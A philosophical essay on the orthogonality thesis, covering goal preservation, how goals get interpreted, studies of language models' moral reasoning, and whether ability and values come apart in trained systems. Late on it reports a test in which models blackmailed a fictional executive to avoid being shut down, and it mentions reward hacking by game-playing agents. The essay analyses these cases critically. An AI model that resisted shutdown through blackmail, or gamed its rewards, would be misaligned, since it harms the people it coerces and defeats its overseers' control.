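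Dung thinks Müller and Cannon have misread the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. On Dung's reading, the thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, so more intelligent machines could still tend to be better at moral reasoning. If Dung is right, both premises can be about general intelligence and the charge of equivocation fails. The dispute then depends on whether a machine that could revise its final goal would ever have a reason to.

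### How a goal preserves itself

A generally intelligent agent usually would not revise its goals, according to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy. A paperclip maximizer that considers making thumbtacks instead can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and none by switching, it will keep its goal.

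The argument depends on how the machine judges the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and conclude that the power to rewrite one's own goals is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting them and judges the future by its current goal. A paperclip maximizer that does both would judge every future by its number of paperclips, even a future in which it no longer wanted any. If it judged each future by whatever goal it would have by then, it would do best to adopt a goal that anything satisfies. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) notes that the proof also assumes an agent that always takes the best action and has perfect knowledge of its environment. A real machine might accept a small change to its goal without seeing where it would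 lead.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that final goals can be stable, which is the point in dispute. But a machine that already cared about worthiness was never single-minded, and the critic still has to explain how learning what is worthy could motivate a machine that didn't.

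Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer rewrites its final goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that it would not do so under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory designed partly to protect agents from this kind of blackmail. A captor with different goals could just as easily force a conservationist machine to start making paperclips, so such exceptions don't favour good goals.

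It is also doubtful that they violate the orthogonality thesis, despite what the title of the 2020 paper suggests. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong treats the thesis as a claim about the states an agent can be in, not about how its goals change over time. But a defender of the thesis can't dismiss every change of goal this way. Armstrong excludes the goal of being an idiot from the thesis partly because an agent with that goal would not stay intelligent for long. If intelligent machines reliably gave up the goal of making paperclips after reflection, that goal would begin to look like another exception.

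Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, doubt that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. This resembles the wide-scope form of the instrumental principle, which the would-be poisoner can satisfy by calling off the murder.

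In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal and can see that the wall won't get painted. This seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue, and not just to paint for as long as she feels like it. One of the paper's authors answers that a superintelligence might pursue an end without caring about it the way people care about theirs.

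Even if Southan and colleagues are right about what rationality requires, a machine designed to maximize the total number of future paperclips will protect its goal. Their argument shows at most that intelligence alone does not keep goals fixed, and it gives no reason to expect a machine's new goal to be better than the one it replaced.

### Goals that need interpreting

These arguments rest on the assumption that the machine's goals are completely clear. Häggström suspects that people change their goals so readily because theirs are less clear. He suggests that the human closest to the maximizer in dedication is a heroin addict who robs his own mother to pay for the next dose. But a real machine's goals might be unclear too.

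Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even the goal of maximizing paperclips is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or would snap if anyone used it. If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, the machine has to leave some paper in the world and some people to use the paperclips.

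The argument that agents preserve their goals cannot settle how a machine should define "paperclip". The machine can't choose between two definitions by asking which would lead to more paperclips, because the count depends on the definition. If it chose the definition with the highest count, it would adopt the loosest one it could find. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls this mistake "thinkful wishing". The familiar human example is someone who can't reach the grapes and decides that they were probably sour.

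Some vague goals refer to a fact that settles what they mean. Bostrom imagines a machine told to realize the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. As it learns about the writer, its guesses improve but its goal stays the same. In the words that Petersen quotes from Bostrom, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Until it is certain, the machine can weight each interpretation by how likely it is to be correct:

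Value of a plan = Σ P(interpretation is correct) × value of the plan under that interpretation

Suppose the machine is 60% sure that the note in the envelope means useful paperclips and 40% sure that it means anything shaped like one. A plan to make 100 billion microscopic clips, which are useless, has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40, in billions of clips. A plan to make 50 billion ordinary clips is worth 50 under either interpretation, so the machine chooses it. This calculation works because the note determines which interpretation is correct.

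When an agent has several goals that conflict, there may be no note. Petersen tells a story about the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. A colleague, the philosopher Ernest Nagel, advised him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa is supposed to have answered, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Petersen invents some scores to illustrate the problem:

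| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If research, comfort and culture have weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Both sets of weights are consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine which to use. Raiffa and his wife did the real calculation with ten objectives. They then committed themselves in every way except formally, and waited a week to see how they slept. If sleeping badly would have changed their minds, they were checking the weights against other things they cared about.

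### From coherence to ethics

Petersen's earlier paper argues that a machine in this position might reason its way to ethics. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers can't spell out a complex goal in advance, so the machine has to learn it.
2. The machine can't check its final goal against a further goal, because the further goal would then be the real final one. It can only look for the interpretation that fits best with its other beliefs and aims.
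3. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself will see no sharp line between itself and the later machines that carry on its project, or between itself and the people who started the project.
4. So it will try to make its goal cohere with its designers' goals and, since no sharp line separates them from other people, with everyone's.
5. Reasoning from everyone's goals in this way is very close to ethical reasoning.

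The second step is a good account of how anyone could learn what they ultimately want. Petersen's example is Dickens's Scrooge, who comes to prefer good cheer to money. We can say that he acquired a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and learned what happiness involved. Petersen sees no sharp line between the two descriptions.

The fourth step is much weaker. A woman may know why her parents raised her to take over the family bakery, and her ambitions may have grown out of theirs, but she can still decide to become a pilot. Similarly, a machine could trace its goal back to its designers and remain coherent without treating their wishes as a guide to what the goal means. As Petersen notes, the philosopher Allan Gibbard thought it possible to imagine a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering.

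Petersen estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. Even this depends on their having goals complex enough to need learning. If designers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, and this simple goal were enough for a superintelligence, people would "still be in serious trouble". In the later paper he describes his argument as the best comfort he could offer, though "pretty cold".

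### Language-model agents

Language-model agents are more like Scrooge than like the paperclip maximizer. Developers train them to treat a user's request as their main goal, divide it into smaller goals and work out what the user really meant. An agent asked to cut a hospital's costs should consider whether the user would be happy for it to close a ward, and it could go on to ask why it follows users' requests at all. Nobody has written down a definite answer to that second question. The agent's aims, if it has any, are implicit in the billions of numbers adjusted in training. It might want to help people, to win their approval, or to finish whatever task it has been given. All these aims could produce the same behaviour on an ordinary day, but they might lead to very different plans if the agent considered what it would do after ten years of running the hospital unsupervised.

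Training an agent to complete assigned tasks could discourage it from changing its goals, because it will usually fail if it swaps its task for another. But it will succeed more often if it thinks carefully about what a request is for, so training could also encourage reasoning that might lead it to reinterpret its goals.

Thinking about a goal does not always change it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't reason their thirst away, and an agent's tendency to follow instructions might be just as hard to reason away. Dung suggests that the final goals of human beings may be basic drives like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers are a problem for this suggestion, because some of them starve to death for a cause even though they still feel hungry. But something else they care about, such as their country's independence, overrides their hunger.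 In reflecting, they seem to have set one of their values against another, which an agent with several aims could also do.

An agent that planned years ahead would have a reason to rank its aims, since otherwise pursuing one might ruin another. It would then have a reason to protect that ranking. The argument that agents preserve their goals may therefore apply to language-model agents, but only once they have finished interpreting their goals, and it gives no basis for predicting which interpretation they will choose.

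Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if there are moral truths that every intelligent agent discovers and obeys. The number of possible places could also fall in between, in which case designers would have to find out which ones were good for people and start the AI near one of those.

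### Does interpretation require reasonableness?

An agent can interpret a goal well without being reasonable itself. If interpretation did require being reasonable, the goals that agents settle on might all be reasonable ones. An office manager who asks for plenty of paperclips doesn't want the corridors filled with them, and to interpret that request well, an agent must know what people consider reasonable. But it can know this as a fact about them, as an anthropologist knows what a community considers chaste. An agent that wants to do what its user meant will be guided by the user's idea of what is reasonable, while an agent that wants only to satisfy the wording can use the same knowledge to find a loophole.

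Interpretation also requires judgments about similarity. If a designer shows a machine a sample paperclip and tells it to make more things like that, the machine has to recognize that the shape matters and the dust on the surface doesn't. Logic alone would allow it to interpret "things like that" as paperclips until the end of the year and thumbtacks afterwards. To reject that reading, it must judge which differences are important. Broome thought a similar judgment was needed before anyone could call a person's preferences inconsistent. Reasoning about goals therefore seems to depend on something like a standard of reasonableness. But this standard is about which things belong together, and a machine could apply it perfectly while making things that are not worth making.

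The standard may also fail to settle the choice, as it perhaps does with staples. The agent then has to fall back on its other aims or choose arbitrarily. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig holds that a fully autonomous agent can change its goals. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on his work, he thinks the agent's values control these changes, which also depend on how it understands its goals. This allows for far more revision than Häggström's maximizer would make. An agent that cared about people as well as paperclips might well decide, on reflection, that it had enough paperclips, though if its only other value were tidiness, it might just change how it arranged them.

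## Do language models that reason better judge moral questions better?

An agent that reflects on its goals can improve them only if it can tell better goals from worse ones. Skill at reasoning might give it that ability. Researchers can test this with language models, because there are many of them, they differ greatly in ability, and they can all answer the same moral questions.

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not the quality of moral advice, so even a perfect correlation between reasoning and moral judgment would not refute it. But a correlation would support Peter Railton's suggestion that factual and moral learning depend on each other, and it would partly justify the common belief that smarter machines are more moral.

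Whether researchers find a correlation depends on what they count as good moral judgment. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks, or standard tests, define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions. Good moral judgment might mean agreeing with most people, mentioning the considerations that experts think important, giving high-minded reasons, or keeping the same verdict when an irrelevant detail changes. A model that does well at one of these may not do well at another.

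### Agreement with the public

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. For example, the car might have to hit either an old man crossing legally or two children crossing illegally. Participants made 40 million such decisions. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave up to 10,000 similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations with between 270 million and 1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

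The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as age, the number of people and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it altered the chance that a model would spare someone. The distance between a model and the public is then

D = √ Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

where mᵢ is the effect of factor i on the model's choices and hᵢ is its effect on people's. Larger models tended to be closer to the public, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. The best-fitting curve was

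D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. Multiplying S by ten multiplies D by about 0.79, a cut of 21%. To halve the distance, a model would need about a thousand times as many parameters.

Some of the models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which is called extended reasoning. These models came closer to human preferences than other models of the same size, but the advantage shrank as models grew. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that extended reasoning cuts the distance from human preferences by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, by 9% for one with 100 billion, and not at all at around 550 billion. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of what extended reasoning adds.

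Closeness to the public's judgments is a questionable ideal, though. Moral Machine participants tended to spare fit people over overweight ones and people of high social status over those of low status. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier comparison of 52 models, found that GPT-4 slightly favoured overweight people and saved the larger group almost every time, which people do less consistently. Both differences increased GPT-4's distance from the public, but many moral philosophers would see nothing wrong with either. A model that refused on principle to consider social status would also score worse on this measure.

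Takemoto notes that the study measures agreement with a mostly Western group of participants, not with a universal moral standard. Larger models may therefore agree more because they know more about public opinion, which a paperclip maximizer would also find useful. Agreement also doesn't reliably improve when developers release a better model. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to the public than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further away than Claude 3 Haiku.

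### Expert criteria

The Moral Machine tests only verdicts, and someone can reach a popular verdict for a bad reason. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning instead, using criteria that 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

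Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning about the case would include or avoid, such as noticing a particular person's interests. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria and weighted each from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model then judged which criteria each answer met. To check that the criteria did not favour one verdict, the team had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. These were the experts' best attempts in about 500 words, so a score well below 1 need not mean poor reasoning.

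Chiu and colleagues tested models on 500 of the dilemmas, concentrating on thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. They compared the scores with the same models' results on tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and with users' ratings. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, which they consider negligible. On average, the traces avoided harmful advice about four times in five but met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another. In one case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model known for its mathematics, missed the risk that students who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and then do badly in their next tournament, while the much smaller GPT-5-mini identified it.

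These results are weaker evidence against a connection than they look. The comparison covered only about 14 models, and in a sample that small a true correlation of 0.5 could easily come out as 0.2. Length also affects the scores, because a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. In each of the five model families with several sizes, a small or medium-sized model scored highest, but when the team adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five.

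A further problem is that companies often publish only a summary of a model's trace, which may leave out considerations in the full trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces met only 32% of the criteria for identifying what matters in a case, the lowest of any model. But when *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026) scored models' answers against the same experts' criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13.

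Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench is unfair to models in another way. The human experts listed the considerations that matter, while the models had to write an analysis without seeing the list, and no good analysis mentions everything. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria. On 100 cases, the criteria written by three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) covered 83.6 to 89.0% of what the human criteria covered. Four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, did nearly as well, at 81.2 to 86.2%.

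The gap was much larger when the models wrote open-ended answers, with the frontier models scoring 68 to 72 and the small ones 53 to 58. One explanation is that small models have learned which considerations matter but are worse at bringing them into an argument unprompted. Reasoning ability would then improve the use of moral knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

Other results in the same paper make this explanation less convincing. Two newer small models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored 72.4 and 69.7 for their open-ended answers on all 500 cases, about level with GPT-5.4 at 70.2. The four weak models were older, so the gap may reflect their training more than their size. Writing a list is also easier in one respect, since a list can mention honesty and kindness without settling what to do when they conflict. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method does not test whether a model's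 recommendation follows from its reasoning.

They also think that many of the human-written criteria were too narrow. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of them broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. After language models rewrote those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria probably were too demanding, but loosening any test raises scores, and language models did both the rewriting and the marking. All 13 models scored between 84 and 92 on the new version, which makes it less useful for comparing them and so for testing whether better reasoners judge moral questions better.

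### Principled language

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stage want to avoid punishment, those at the fourth appeal to law and social order, and those at the fifth and sixth appeal to abstract principles such as human rights. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford.

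In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put this dilemma and five others to 13 models. They used a language model to assign a stage to each of more than 600 answers, and 86% fell in the two highest stages. About 20% of people reason at those stages, and half reason at stage 4. Larger models scored slightly higher, but every model averaged at least 5, including the smallest, Ministral 8B, which averaged 5.17.

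Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models' answers are "moral ventriloquism". Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, rewards answers that mention dignity and rights. A model could learn to talk like a morally mature person without reasoning like one. This would explain why model size makes so little difference. The researchers admit that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what alignment training aims for, so a high score could reflect real success at that aim.

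As a partial check, they looked at Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model with less moral training. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, as they expected, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B's 5.00. The comparison therefore supports their suspicion about vocabulary more than the one about stages.

They also found that some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was greatest in three medium-sized models and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, two large models trained for reasoning. This is some evidence that reasoning training brings a model's moral choices into line with its arguments, but GPT-OSS-120B, also a reasoning model, was among the worst. It is also doubtful that a choice can belong to a stage at all. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons,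 and someone at stage 4 might tell Heinz not to steal the drug because it is against the law, or to steal it because it is his duty as a husband.

Each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, which Kasat and colleagues take as another bad sign. That conclusion seems hasty, because a person who always reasons from principles would also stay at one stage, even while paying close attention to the differences between stealing a drug and breaking a promise.

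### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model might imitate moral reasoning well enough to perform without being competent. UAB, the university of one of the researchers, gives the example of a hospital that wants an AI model to decide who gets an organ transplant. A model that has only learned what such decisions usually sound like may decide wrongly when a patient's case is unusual.

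Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that most studies compare a model's verdicts with a supposed correct answer. They would rather assess whether its reasoning is good, reasonable and consistent. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticize the use of prepackaged scenarios. The writer of such a scenario has already picked out the facts that matter, which may be the hardest part of the decision for a doctor with a thick file and a distressed family.

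Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, alongside tests that look for evidence of competence. An obvious adversarial test is to change an irrelevant detail in a moral question and see whether the model's verdict changes.

### Stability under irrelevant changes

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 contested situations from an online forum and added an emotion to each. For example, the parent in "Completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" now felt relief or sadness while doing it. Seven models then rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7.

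Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones often lowered them, especially in small models. Qwen-3-8B's ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24. Four people who rated 100 of the situations did not show this pattern. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one.

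Saim and Jiang also used sets of claims with clearer answers. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion made Llama 3.1 8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the sets. The figure was 7% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and 3% for GPT-5.1. Size doesn't explain everything, since GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, got the order wrong in 16% of the sets, while Qwen-3-30B, which is not much larger, did so in only 4%.

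These results are fairly good evidence that more capable models are harder to distract. But as Saim and Jiang point out, GPT-5.1's steadiness might also mean that it ignores emotions when they matter. Remorse, for instance, made most people's actions more acceptable to the models, and taking remorse into account is not obviously a mistake, so a model with stable judgments may still be judging badly.

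*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to a direct experiment on whether a model that learns to argue better about moral questions also judges them better. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and training strengthened the tendencies that had produced the winners.

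The researchers tested the model before and after training on moral questions of other kinds:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on a hard case when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Takes the storyteller's side, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

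The trained model was more decisive, but its judgment was no better and perhaps slightly worse. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less. Stability was easy to produce even without training. When shown four well-chosen examples, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the hard cases, but it accepted the user's framing 29% of the time.

This is good evidence that consistency is a poor substitute for correctness. It is weaker evidence about reasoning ability, because the training may not have improved the model's reasoning. The model rewarded arguments it already rated highly. After training, when comparing arguments written by people, it agreed with human readers about as often as before on the pairs it could decide, and it left more pairs undecided. The researchers trained only one small model, once with each method. A model that had become much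 better at finding flaws in arguments might have done better on the fables.

### Size, opinion and alignment training

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because few of them measured reasoning ability. Takemoto's main result is about model size. A large model has absorbed more facts and more human opinions than a small one, and either could bring its judgments closer to the public's without improving its reasoning. His regression includes reasoning only as a yes-or-no label, so it doesn't distinguish a model that reasons well from one that reasons at length but badly. MoReBench compares moral scores with reasoning ability, but it does so for few models, and its scores depend on length and on summaries.

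Alignment training makes all these correlations harder to interpret. Developers tend to put the most work into aligning their most capable models, which have the most users and could do the most harm. Suppose a company spends ten times as much on its new model as on its old one, and divides the money between teaching it mathematics and teaching it to give careful moral advice. Both skills will improve, and they will correlate strongly across the company's models, even if learning mathematics did nothing to improve the advice. Takemoto compared models within families and allowed for release dates, which helps, but neither adjustment measures how much alignment training a model received.

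Alignment training can also hide a real connection between reasoning and moral judgment. If it teaches models of all sizes to mention rights and avoid harmful advice, they will all do well on a test that rewards those things. This may be why Kasat and colleagues found so little difference between models.

But models also acquire moral knowledge before alignment training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. It examined the models' internal activity for signs of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven base models already distinguished each concern from social convention. The further training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B it made care more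 distinct, while in Qwen2.5 7B it made all five concerns less distinct.

A model picks up moral distinctions while learning to predict what people write, which fits Railton's suggestion. But the distinctions were not clearer in larger models. Among the base models, they were sharpest in Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smallest. Telling loyalty from fairness is also much easier than deciding what to do when they conflict, such as whether to report a friend who has cheated.

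### An experiment on reasoning ability

To isolate reasoning ability, researchers would have to change it while holding alignment training fixed. They could start with one base model and make four versions of it:

| | Without alignment training | With alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ordinary text | A | B |
| Extra training in reasoning | C | D |

The reasoning training would consist of mathematics, programming and logic puzzles with checkable answers, and would include nothing about morality. Versions A and B would get an equal amount of extra training on ordinary text, so that C and D would not have the advantage of more training. All four would also need brief training in answering questions, because base models often give unusable replies.

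The effect of reasoning on moral judgment is C's score on moral questions minus A's without alignment training, and D's score minus B's with it. Suppose C is far better than A at mathematics but no better at moral questions, while D is clearly better than B at both. Reasoning would then help a model apply what alignment training had taught it, but would not produce good moral judgment by itself. If C also beat A on moral questions, Railton's suggestion would have much stronger support than it has now.

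An easier first step would be to compare the same model's answers with extended reasoning switched on and off, since its alignment training is the same either way. Takemoto tested some models both ways but combined them with other reasoning models in the analysis. This method is limited because the switch changes how long a model reasons, not how well it can reason.

The choice of moral questions would matter as much as the choice of models. Some pairs of cases should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the narrator's mood, and others in something important, such as whether a patient consented to an operation. A model that never changes its verdict would do well on the first kind of pair and badly on the second. Experts should mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and the answers should be of similar length.

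It would also help to separate moral questions that are hard because of the facts from those that are hard because of the values. Whether a new rule for an emergency ward will save lives depends on facts about queues and staffing, so better reasoning should help any agent answer that question, even one that cares nothing for the patients. How much pain would justify lying to a patient is a question about values, and experts may not agree on the answer. To study questions of this second kind, researchers could give several copies of a model different moral outlooks and then train them all in mathematics and logic. If their answers moved closer together, reasoning itself would seem to favour some moral views over others.

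## Do ability and values come apart in trained systems?

A language model can recognize that an act is wrong and do it anyway. In one test, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave models access to a fictional company's email and the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that a man was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, quote typical reasoning from a model that decided to threaten him. The reasoning describes the plan as being in an "ethical gray area" and as something that "could be considered blackmail", but the model goes ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal.

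Good moral judgment therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct. Critics of the orthogonality thesis can accept this, and even that a brilliant and ruthless machine is possible, but still argue that people are unlikely to train one. A trained system gets its abilities and values from the same process, and often from the same data, so the two may be hard to separate in practice.

### Responding to evidence and to people

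Peter Railton gives one version of this argument when he suggests that factual and moral learning depend on each other. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton considers whether there is a "root connection" between becoming fully responsive to evidence and becoming fully responsive to the ethical features of a situation. If there is, ethical responsiveness could be hard to remove from any generally intelligent system without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence.

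The connection between ability and values is easy to believe in children. A girl who wants to know why her brother is crying has to question her first guess, imagine what he saw, and change her mind when he explains. Later she will need the same habits to judge whether a witness is lying.

But someone can respond to an ethical feature either by noticing it or by caring about it. If Railton means noticing, his hypothesis doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis, since a good con man is skilled at noticing such features. If he means caring, then a capable system that stops caring should get worse at other things too, which researchers can test.

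### Values as a filter

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that ability needs values because an agent has far too many options to examine. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ (roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸) possible sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. An intelligent agent must therefore attend only to the few things that are relevant. Heylighen thinks that animals use values to do this. For example, an animal that dreads pain will avoid a thorn bush without considering everything that might follow from walking into it.

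According to Heylighen, language models learn what is relevant from human writing. They learn which continuations of a text are plausible, and since most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, plausible answers tend to be decent as well as correct. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, its answer will cover machinery and materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero.

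An agent does need some way to decide what to ignore, but a filter can serve any goal. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. They estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win and concentrate on the promising ones. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to pay attention to cheap steel, reliable electricity and people who might interfere.

Heylighen thinks this would fail outside a closed world like chess. Hurricanes, termites, tree roots and software bugs could all disrupt a paperclip factory, and no machine could list every such obstacle, let alone work out the best response to each. This is a good argument that no machine could plan perfectly. But human companies make paperclips without such a list, and a machine could be far better at it than they are without planning perfectly.

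The argument about language models has a different weakness, because human writing is also full of villains. A plausible continuation of a story about a ruthless machine has the machine do something ruthless. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains much of the blackmail. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, it taught them good behaviour almost entirely through ordinary chats, in which they could not use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the models seem to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved the way AIs often do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude.

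Heylighen mentions that a model might resort to blackmail to help its user, and expects safety training to prevent such obvious wrongs. If he is right, the model's decency comes partly from that extra training and not just from learning to write plausibly. A language model probably does acquire knowledge and values together, as he says. But it acquires many conflicting sets of values, and the situation helps determine which of them its behaviour reflects.

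### Rewards that make learning easier

Another argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Suppose researchers want an agent to finish the video game Minecraft, which means killing a dragon after a long series of preparations. Rewarding the agent only when it wins fails in practice, because it would almost never get a reward to learn from. If winning took 20 steps and an untrained agent had a one in ten chance of stumbling on each, it would win about once in 10²⁰ games. If every step earned a reward, it would need only about ten tries per step, or about 200 in all.

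An agent rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to finish the game than one rewarded only for finishing. Goals and ability are not independent under this kind of training, because some goals produce better learners. Human evolution may be similar. Few people want as many descendants as possible, but most want food, friends, status and safety for their children, and people who wanted those things tended to leave descendants.

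This makes some goals more likely than others in trained systems. But in Minecraft it favours curiosity and acquiring resources, and a powerful machine that wanted resources for their own sake is close to what people fear. Where agents depend on one another, learning might also favour affection and loyalty, as evolution did in humans, though evolution gave them rivalry too. The difficulty also concerns how an agent learns, not what it can want afterwards. Once an agent can reach the dragon, its designers can stop rewarding exploration and reward only winning.

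Dung thinks reinforcement learning mostly supports the orthogonality thesis. Designers can train a system to excel at earning rewards under almost any reward function (the rule that determines which results earn rewards), even if the rewards don't correspond to anything worthwhile. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to earn points very competently by moving in circles indefinitely, though the aim was pointless and nobody meant the game to be played that way.

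Dung acknowledges that rewards can't be too rare, which covers the Minecraft case. He also leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the enormous range of abilities a superintelligence would have. This gap is important because moving in circles takes much less understanding than running a company or a laboratory. If only a few reward functions could produce such general ability, they would indirectly limit the goals these systems could have.

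A system's goal also may not be to earn whatever its designers reward. If a program gets a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the screen, it may learn to run to the right instead. Dung avoids some of this difficulty by treating a goal as a pattern in behaviour, but two patterns can be identical in training and differ once someone moves the coin. Designers therefore have less control over a system's goal than over the reward, which they can choose freely.

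Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting text, before any reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Heylighen himself notes that such ratings would be far too inefficient for teaching them facts. This order makes it easier to separate ability from values, because the early stage produces a model that can write as almost any character, and a later stage, which takes much less compute, makes it behave mostly like one of them.

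### Values that change with understanding

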